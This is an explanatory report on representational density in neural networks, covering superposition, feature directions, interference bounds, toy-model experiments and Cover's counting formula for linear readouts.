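# Representational density in neural networks: how richer internal representations make behaviours possible

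## Activations, features and the meaning of representational density

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Representational density is a measure of how many separate properties of the input a later part of the network can recover from a list of a given length. It matters for behaviour because the later parts compute the output from these lists alone. If two inputs produce identical lists at some stage, every later stage must treat them identically, even if they look very different to a person.

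### Layers, weights and the running vector

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list. It computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products, with a different set of weights for each output. With weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 5 give 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1. Most networks then apply a nonlinear function to the results. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

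Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change from input to input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each output of such a weighted sum a neuron, and the neuron's value on a given input its activation. The full list of activations at one layer is the activation vector, and its length is the layer's width, m. The vector is a point in m-dimensional space, so we can describe directions in that space and the angles between them.

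Transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, pass vectors along in a particular way. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, from the first layer to the last. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, give the rule by which a layer updates the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, it is:

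new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the vector into an inner layer that is usually much wider, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to width m. Both components add their output to the vector, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the vector by a separate set of weights for that token. The token with the highest score is the model's prediction for the next token.

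The residual stream has the same width at every layer. A result computed in the third layer and used in the twentieth must be stored in the same m numbers as everything else the layers have written. Much of this information has no direct bearing on the next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which the computation occupies thousands of dimensions but the prediction depends only on how the vector lines up with the final scoring weights.

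### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat it as a function that assigns a number to each text, so a feature exists independently of any model. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and warned against committing to one too early. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on what the model does. If an observer can recover a property from the activations but the network never uses it, the property is a represented feature under Garg and colleagues' definition but not a feature under Barez and colleagues'. The looser definition is more convenient for studying density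 because it treats whether the network uses a feature as a separate question.

How does a vector carry the values of many features at once? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. It assigns each feature i a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space and holds that the activation vector h is approximately a sum:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, and the sum runs over all d features. If a text is in French, the network adds the "French" direction to the vector. A feature with the value zero contributes nothing. The best-known example is from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the step from feature values to vector is linear. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

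This is a hypothesis, and its strong form, which covers every feature a network uses, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as two language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and others that represent the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak form, that some features have linear directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Results also depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, a weighted sum of activations could tell white discs from black ones with an accuracy of only 62 to 75%. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "the opponent's", because the network was encoding the board relative to the player. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation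 is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The same condition applies to any theorem that starts from the sum above.

Nearly all of this work also assumes that features are sparse, meaning that only k of the d features are active on any one input. A sentence about tax law, for example, does not usually mention dogs or chess openings. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns in which features can be active. With 1,000 features, of which at most three are active at a time, about 167 million patterns are possible.

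### Reading a feature back

A readout is a rule that recovers a value or a decision from an activation vector. A linear readout uses only a weighted sum, with one set of weights vᵢ for feature i. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the result splits into two parts, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out:

readout of i = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, with j running over the other features

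The dot stands for the inner product, which is zero when two directions are perpendicular and grows as they align. The first part is the signal, and the second is interference, the contribution of other features to the measurement of feature i. A feature j interferes only if it is active on the current input and its direction overlaps with the readout weights for i. Sparsity therefore reduces interference, because most terms in the second part are zero on any given input.

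A linear readout can recover a feature without interference even when the feature directions are not perpendicular. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the two overlap considerably. Reading "cat" with the weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy direction. The weights (0, 1.25) do the same for "happy". Each readout only has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction. With a third feature in the same plane, a linear readout has some interference, because in general no direction in the plane is perpendicular to two others at once.

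Interference can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. In these networks, the word "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". Because the two words tend to occur together, this interference usually moved the reading toward the correct value.

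### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which they can still be read back. Prieto and colleagues make this exact with two conditions on a set of features:

1. Each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder (a readout for all the features together) recovers every one of them to a chosen accuracy.

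Accuracy here is the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

Three colours in two dimensions illustrate both conditions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that every pair overlaps. If no mixture contains more than two of the three, its position in the plane determines the mixture. If all three can be present, it no longer does. For example, a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) land on the same point, so no readout can separate them.

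Many authors describe superposition more simply, as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. This description does not quite match Prieto and colleagues' two conditions. The overlapping "cat" and "happy" features meet both conditions, even though there are as many dimensions as features. When a layer has more features than dimensions, at least two of them must overlap, but it may not be possible to read the features back.

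Researchers first became interested in superposition because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, cites an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of the neurons. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, because if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to represent several features.

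Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. The first feature, when active, now gives the neurons the values (0.71, 0.71), and the second gives them (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic. Yet the two directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly. Shi and colleagues point out that the rotated arrangement does not meet the first condition for superposition. Changing the measurement axes can make neurons look polysemantic without changing the overlap between feature directions.

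No operation in the residual stream singles out individual axes, so features may lie at any angle to them. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which might encourage features to line up with the axes. Even there, mixed neurons can arise when the network has no more features than dimensions. The research note describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution computes the squares of x + y and x − y and takes the difference, so every neuron responds to both inputs although the problem has only two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew the features in advance. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, which seems right because researchers do not know the true features of such a model.

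Researchers often estimate the features a model represents by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. They then look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to describe what it represents.

### Four things that "density" can mean

"Representational density" has no single agreed meaning, and Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities called "capacity", a related term. In this report, density means the number of features per dimension that a stated kind of readout can recover to a stated accuracy, which is the sense that bears most directly on behaviour. It is close to what Shi and colleagues call the packing degree, but packing degree counts only overlapping features. A layer with one clean neuron per feature therefore has a packing degree of zero and a density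 of one.

The definition of density has to include the readout, because the same activations can have different densities under different readouts. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two on-or-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A readout with a ReLU treats a positive h as the first feature being active and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both are active and cancel out. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this readout explains about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. At a required accuracy of 95%, h therefore has a density of two with the ReLU readout and zero with a linear one.

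Three other quantities are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the ratio of features to width, d/m, which counts directions whether or not anything can read them. In the example, it is two for both readouts. For real models, the researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses the length of its feature list, usually as a multiple of the width, so dividing that length by m only reflects the researcher's choice.

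Effective dimensionality is the number of dimensions over which activations vary. A common measure, which *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies to hidden activations, is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. It equals the width, m, if the activations vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary along a single line. Effective dimensionality can never exceed the width, but the number of readable features can. For example, the two features in one number have an effective dimensionality of one. Effective dimensionality can also be far below the width. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, Guda found fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the part of the residual stream closest to the next-token prediction. That figure depends on how varied the prompts are, and it is not the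 number of features in the model.

Capability density measures a model's performance relative to its number of parameters, and is distinct from representational density. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as "capacity density", defined as the number of parameters (chiefly weights) that a reference model would need to match a given model's test performance, divided by the number the given model has. A model that performs like a reference model of twice its size has a density of two. The paper estimated that the density of the best openly available models doubled about every 3.3 months. The measure does not involve activations, and better training data could raise it without changing how many features each dimension carries.

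There are mathematical limits on how many readable features fit into a given width, though estimates for trained models are harder to obtain. A high density would not produce a behaviour by itself. For example, a model that reads "The cat is happy and the dog is not" and has to say which animal is happy must first store the features "cat", "dog" and "happy" in its activation vectors. Later layers must read these features despite interference and relate them, so that "happy" goes with the cat and not with the dog. From these they must compute the answer, which the sentence does not state outright. Finally, the model must express the answer by giving "cat" a higher score than any other token.

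## How more features than dimensions fit into one vector

When a layer has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap. Sparsity keeps the resulting interference low because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. As in the earlier example, sharing a dimension lets a layer store two features in a single number.

### Two features in one number, three in a plane

In that example h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. In matrix form this code is W = [1, −1], with one column per feature. The ReLU readout estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The best linear readouts are 0.01 + h/2 for the first and 0.01 − h/2 for the second.

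| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU readout (f₁, f₂) | Best linear readout (f₁, f₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| First only | 0.0099 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.51, −0.49 |
| Second only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49, 0.51 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The ReLU readout misses both features when they are active together, so its total expected squared error over the two features is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. Storing the first feature perfectly and always reading the second as zero would give an error of 0.01, which is 50 times as large. Shi and colleagues show that sharing has the lower error whenever the features are active on less than half of inputs. Each feature has an error of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099, which gives the R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.99.

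The linear readout stays at an R² of 0.5 because half of the variation in h always comes from the other feature. Its total error is 0.0099, the same as if the layer kept only one feature and guessed the average of the other, so sharing the dimension gains nothing here with a linear readout.

Three features fit into a plane in a similar way. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, like the three colours earlier, so every pair has an inner product of −1/2. The readout for each feature takes the inner product of the vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is exact for any t. If two features are active, each with value t, the readout gives t/2 for each of them and zero for the third, so it identifies the right pair but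 halves their values.

If all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero. The vector is then the same as when nothing is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, all three are active together on about one input in a million.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

A better arrangement of the directions cannot remove the overlap altogether. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared overlaps have a minimum total:

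Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

The sum counts each pair twice. Its minimum is zero when there are as many dimensions as features, and grows roughly with the square of d once features far outnumber dimensions. The formula gives a minimum of 2 for two features in one dimension and 1.5 for three features in two dimensions, and both small codes reach it exactly.

The bound follows from the d-by-d table of all inner products between the directions. Each diagonal entry is a direction's product with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to d. This total is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the table stretches space along its principal axes. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the table, and it is smallest when the m eigenvalues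 are equal, which gives m × (d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m as the minimum sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. The directions reach this minimum when they spread evenly over the space, with no axis favoured.

Dividing the total by the d(d − 1) terms in the sum gives the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average. This is the Welch bound:

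largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))]

When d is much larger than m, the right-hand side approaches 1/√m, so adding more features hardly raises this minimum, but widening the layer lowers it.

The reading error caused by overlap between features depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues calculate this error for d uncorrelated features with equal variance σ², stored in m dimensions. If a linear readout measures each feature along its own direction, the total squared error is at least σ²d(d − m)/m. Choosing the readout weights separately from the feature directions can lower this to σ²(d − m), the minimum for any linear readout. The layer would have the same error if it stored m features perfectly and dropped the rest.

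A related quantity describes how the features divide the available dimensions among themselves. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where j runs over all features, including i itself. For directions of length one, this is 1 divided by 1 plus the feature's total squared overlap with the others. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, meaning a full dimension of its own. Each feature in the opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in the triangle has 2/3. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most m, so capacity works like a fixed budget.

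Capacity depends only on the features' directions, not on how they are read out. The two features in one number each have a capacity of 1/2, however well a readout recovers them. If features are independent and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of feature i's variance that a suitably scaled linear readout along its direction explains. In that case, a low capacity means that this linear readout recovers the feature poorly, but a nonlinear readout may still recover it well.

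### Random directions in a layer of 4,096 dimensions

Language models have layers thousands of numbers wide, and at that width random directions are close to the best possible arrangement. Suppose m = 4,096 and each of a direction's 4,096 entries is set to +1/64 or −1/64 by a coin flip, a construction Garg and colleagues use in one of their proofs. The overlap between two such directions is a sum of 4,096 small terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. By the bound on total squared overlap, no arrangement of 100,000 features can have a typical overlap below 0.0153.

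Suppose that k features are active, each with value 1, and that a linear readout measures every feature along its own direction. Each active feature adds an error of about 1/64 to the reading of every other feature. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the combined error is about √k/64. The last column of the table shows how many inactive features, out of 100,000 features, would read above 0.5 by chance, closer to 1 than to 0.

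| Active features, k | Typical readout noise | Inactive features reading above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 15,000 |

Whether a noise of 0.16 is acceptable depends on how the next layer uses the reading. If it checks for one feature, it gets a false alarm on about one input in 1,500. If it checks for all 100,000, it gets about 70 false alarms per input, almost as many as the 100 features that are actually active. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 reduces the false alarms to one or two per input, but the layer then misses about one of the 100 active features. With 1,000 active features, no threshold separates the two groups well, because the noise is half as large as the signal.

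The choice of readout matters even more when accuracy means the share of variance explained. With 100 of 100,000 features active, each feature is active on 0.1% of inputs and has a variance of 0.001. The interference has a variance of 100/4096, or 0.024, on every input. A linear readout therefore explains about 4% of a feature's variance. Applying the threshold of 0.65 and outputting 1 or 0 raises this to about 97%. At a required accuracy of 95%, the layer has a density of about 24 features per dimension with the threshold and zero with a linear readout.

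These figures assume that features are either on or off, have equal strength, and occur independently. Features in a trained model vary in strength and often occur together, and training can produce directions that suit those patterns.

### What small networks learn to store

Elhage and colleagues tested which arrangements training produces, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each artificial input was a list of d feature values. Each value was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into m numbers. To reconstruct each feature, it read those numbers along that feature's own direction, added a constant called a bias, and applied a ReLU. Training reduced the squared difference between the original list and the reconstruction, with each feature's error weighted by the feature's importance. A comparison network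 had no ReLU.

In one experiment, networks had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The network without a ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, starting with opposite pairs like the code [1, −1]. When directions had small positive overlaps, the network learned a slightly negative bias, which pushed weak interference below zero so the ReLU removed it.

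To find out when features begin to share a dimension, the researchers returned to the case of two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were active from 100% of inputs down to 1%. After training, the second feature took up the whole dimension, shared it with the first, or was not represented. The boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp and largely matched those predicted by directly calculating which of the codes [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] had the lowest error.

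In the on-or-off example, suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is no greater than 1. If they share a dimension, both are lost whenever they occur together, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I). Dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of pI. Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). This limit falls as the second feature becomes less important, from 50% of inputs when the two are equally important to about 9% when the second is a tenth as important.

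Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He found another possible outcome when both features are important and often active, in which the best weights are about 0.71 for each feature, with the same sign. The network then stores roughly the sum of the two features and cannot recover them separately.

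A larger experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, but the number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly, staying close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the network kept arranging features in opposite pairs. The fraction of a dimension given to each feature clustered at values that correspond to regular shapes, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. These shapes often lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same small group. At a given level of sparsity, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned.

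The networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together. When there was too little room for this, they placed those features side by side, and with even less room they stored only a combination of them. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, because interference between them would rarely matter.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, independently reproduced parts of these results. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. The finding that rare features share dimensions has better support, because it also follows from a different model that researchers can solve on paper.

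### When sharing a dimension pays

Scherlis and colleagues treated capacity as a limited quantity that training divides among features to reduce error. When it is divided optimally, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise the network could do better by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if added capacity still reduces the error by more than this amount as the feature approaches a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first addition would reduce the error by less.

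Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last. With increasing returns, it always helps to move capacity from one feature to another until the first has none or the second has a full dimension. This explains why so many features in the trained networks had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

To find out when returns diminish, they analysed a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network forms m weighted sums of the features, squares them, adds them up and adds a constant. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the expected error is:

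(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over i ≠ j

The first part measures the error in the network's estimate of each feature's real effect. The second comes from overlap between features, which makes the output depend on products of two features even though the correct answer does not. The kurtosis κ, which is the average of x⁴, is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. High kurtosis gives more weight to the first part, so the network loses less by letting features overlap in order to represent more of them.

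In the best solution, features share dimensions only if κ is greater than 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below 3, the m most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest. Above 3, a feature shares dimensions if its importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on the layer's width and the importance of all the features. Features above this range get their own dimension, and the network ignores those below it. Widening the layer lowers λ, which moves some features from partial to full representation.

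Sparsity matters in this model because it raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis κ is 1.8/p. A feature that is always active has a kurtosis of 1.8, which is too low for features to share dimensions. Sharing becomes possible when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and features can share dimensions even if their importance differs by a factor of almost 90.

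The threshold of 3 is specific to this task and may not hold in a language model. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions overlap in one large group and their capacities vary smoothly with importance, whereas Elhage and colleagues' networks formed small groups with a capacity of 1/2 over a wide range of conditions. But both toy models give dedicated dimensions to the most important features, drop the least important, and let those in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough.

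### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

The main limit on storing many features in one vector is how a later layer reads them out, because the vector has ample room for the information. A layer of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Specifying which 100 of 100,000 on-or-off features are active takes only about 1,140 bits, so the vector could carry this information more than 50 times over.

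Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the network encodes features as a weighted sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's value to within a chosen error, ε. Linear accessibility is particularly relevant to behaviour because each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so that layer can use a linearly accessible feature in a single step.

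If a network represents d features linearly and the readout can be of any kind, a layer width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination of up to k active features. This result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from a small number of measurements. The readout, called basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed vector. With suitable feature directions, this list is exactly the original one. Random directions are suitable with high probability, since they roughly preserve the length of every sparse list of values.

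Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a linear readout applies the same weights every time. In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed error, a linear readout needs a width at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(d/k), and that a width proportional to k² log d is enough. Ignoring the logarithms, ten times as many active features require ten times the width with basis pursuit and about 100 times the width with a linear readout.

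The upper bound uses the random directions described earlier. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features add at most ε of interference in total. Random directions have overlaps this small when the width is proportional to (k/ε)² log d.

The lower bound needs a different argument because it must hold for every choice of directions and readout weights. As in the "cat" and "happy" example, suitable readout weights can keep interference low even when the feature directions are almost parallel, so the Welch bound, which concerns only the directions, does not settle the question. Garg and colleagues instead examine the table of inner products between readouts and directions. If the layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature interferes strongly with the reading of the other. Such pairs must then be so common that at least one readout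 has strong interference from 2k features. At least k of these shift the reading the same way, and activating them together makes the error exceed ε.

This lower bound holds only when the number of features, d, is greater than 5k³/ε², where k is the number of active features and ε is the error. For 100 active features and an error of 0.5, d must be more than 20 million. The proof is also about the worst combination of features, which may be very unusual. In the random layer of 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap among 100,000 directions is below 0.12 with a probability of 99%. Four such overlaps can add up to nearly 0.5, so on this basis we can guarantee an error below 0.5 for only four active features, although a typical set of 100 produces noise of only 0.16.

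Garg and colleagues also proved that when features are on-or-off, adding a bias and a ReLU, or any other increasing function, to the linear readout does not remove the nearly quadratic growth. This is compatible with the large benefit from a threshold in the random layer. A threshold removes small errors that occur on most inputs, but it cannot correct a reading when k interfering features push it past the threshold. The relevance of each result to a trained model depends on how often harmful combinations occur in its data, and training favours representations that make them rare.

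### Many directions, but few active features at once

A high-dimensional space contains many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. At a width of 4,096, a random construction gives about 28,000 directions in which no two overlap by more than 0.1. Doubling the width squares that number, to about 780 million. This exponential growth doesn't show that a layer can use exponentially many features, because the 0.1 limit applies only to pairs, while the reading of a feature depends on its combined overlap with everything that is active. For example, if ten features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps by 0.1 with an eleventh, all with the same sign, the eleventh reads 1 even when it is absent.

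Information can also be lost completely when overlaps are small. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 directions can point from the centre to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the equilateral triangle. Any two of them overlap by only −1/4096, so they are much closer to perpendicular than random directions are. But if all the features are equally active, their directions cancel to zero, as they do in the triangle.

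Any 4,097 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a weighted sum that equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving about half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different lists, each with at most 2,049 active features, that produce the same vector. If features can take positive and negative values, no readout can recover every combination of up to 2,049 active features at this width, no matter how many directions are available.

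Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer cannot extract exponentially many features one by one, because it computes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. It can use any of a huge number of stored features, but its weights fix in advance which features, or mixtures of features, it reads.

Exponential growth also depends on k staying small while d increases. If each feature is active on a fixed share p of inputs, k is about pd and grows as features are added. Elhage and colleagues applied a compressed-sensing bound to this case and found that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the width m. Up to a constant factor, the limit is m/(p log(1/p)). Leaving out that constant, which is unknown, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001.

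## Which distinctions a linear readout can draw

Later layers often have to combine stored features as well as read them back. For example, the choice between "cat" and "pets" as the next word may depend on whether a text mentions a cat, a dog or both. To make such a decision, a linear readout adds a constant to its weighted sum and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. Even without interference, the number of dimensions that the activations span limits how many different decisions linear readouts can make.

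### Sixteen decisions about two features

Two on-or-off features, f₁ and f₂, can occur in four combinations. A decision gives each combination a yes or a no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible decisions. If a layer stores each feature perfectly as a separate number, a linear readout can make 14 of them.

| Kind of decision | How many | Example | Readout (yes if positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all combinations | 2 | Always yes | 1 |
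| Depends on one feature | 4 | The first is true | f₁ − 0.5 |
| Yes for one combination | 4 | Both are true | f₁ + f₂ − 1.5 |
| Yes for three combinations | 4 | At least one is true | f₁ + f₂ − 0.5 |
| Yes for two opposite combinations | 2 | Exactly one is true | None |

A readout for "exactly one is true" would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant w₀ that meet four conditions:

- neither feature is true: w₀ < 0
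- only the first is true: w₁ + w₀ > 0
- only the second is true: w₂ + w₀ > 0
- both are true: w₁ + w₂ + w₀ < 0

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ < 0, but adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ > 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. Geometrically, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

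A linear readout can detect when exactly one feature is true if the layer also stores the product f₁f₂, which is 1 only when both are true. The readout f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ − 0.5 is then positive when exactly one feature is true and negative otherwise, and all 16 decisions are possible. Extra width alone does not help. If a layer of 4,096 numbers stores only f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are now feature directions, every weighted sum of its activations is still a weighted sum of f₁ and f₂. An earlier layer has to compute the product with a nonlinear function.

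### Cover's counting formula

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many decisions a linear readout can make about P points in N dimensions. His theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, gives the number as

2 × Σ C(P − 1, i), with i running from 0 to N − 1

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula assumes a readout without a constant. A constant counts as one more dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains, because it acts like the weight on an activation that always equals 1. Two features and a constant therefore give N = 3, and the formula yields 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Adding the product gives N = 4 and 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

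Cover derived the formula by adding one point at a time, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out the calculation. A linear readout can label the three combinations "neither", "first only" and "second only" in all eight ways. For six of these labellings, the boundary between yes and no can pass through the fourth point, "both", without changing the other labels. A slight tilt of the boundary then puts that point on either side, so each of the six labellings gives two decisions. The other two labellings fix the answer for the fourth point. For example, a readout that answers no to "neither" and yes to each feature alone must answer yes to "both". The total is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 decisions.

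A linear readout can divide a set of points into two classes in every possible way when there are at least as many dimensions as points. With twice as many points as dimensions, it can make exactly half of the possible divisions, and in high dimensions this fraction falls steeply around that ratio, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows. In 100 dimensions, a linear readout can make more than 99.9% of the possible divisions of 150 points, but less than 0.1% for 250 points.

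The formula is exact only for points in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Otherwise there are fewer decisions, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes. For example, three on-or-off features have eight combinations, which form the corners of a cube, and each face of the cube puts four of them in one plane. The formula gives 128 decisions out of 256, but a linear readout can make only 104. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is still an upper limit for any set of points. For ten features, that limit is below 10²⁴, out of about 10³⁰⁸ conceivable decisions.

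These proportions understate what linear readouts can do in practice. Cover's formula weights every decision equally, including arbitrary ones that no task requires. Feature combinations that never occur do not count as points. The formula measures how flexible a representation is, but a layer with little flexibility may still support the few decisions its task requires.

The N in the formula can also be much smaller than the width of the layer, because it counts only the independent directions in which the activations vary. A direction with little variation counts as much as any other, but using it requires large weights, which also amplify any noise along it. Effective dimensionality counts such directions only slightly, so it is often a better guide to the decisions a readout can make in a noisy system.

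### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have studied the same limit in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in flexible behaviour. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, followed by picture A′ or B′, and has to respond only if the two belong together (A with A′, or B with B′). This is the other missing decision, "both or neither". If one group of neurons represents the first picture and another the second, no weighted sum of their activity can trigger the right response. Adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the first picture was A makes it possible.

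Such a neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning its response to one variable depends on another. A neuron that sums its responses to the two pictures also has mixed selectivity, but it adds no dimension to the representation and doesn't let a linear readout make any new decisions.

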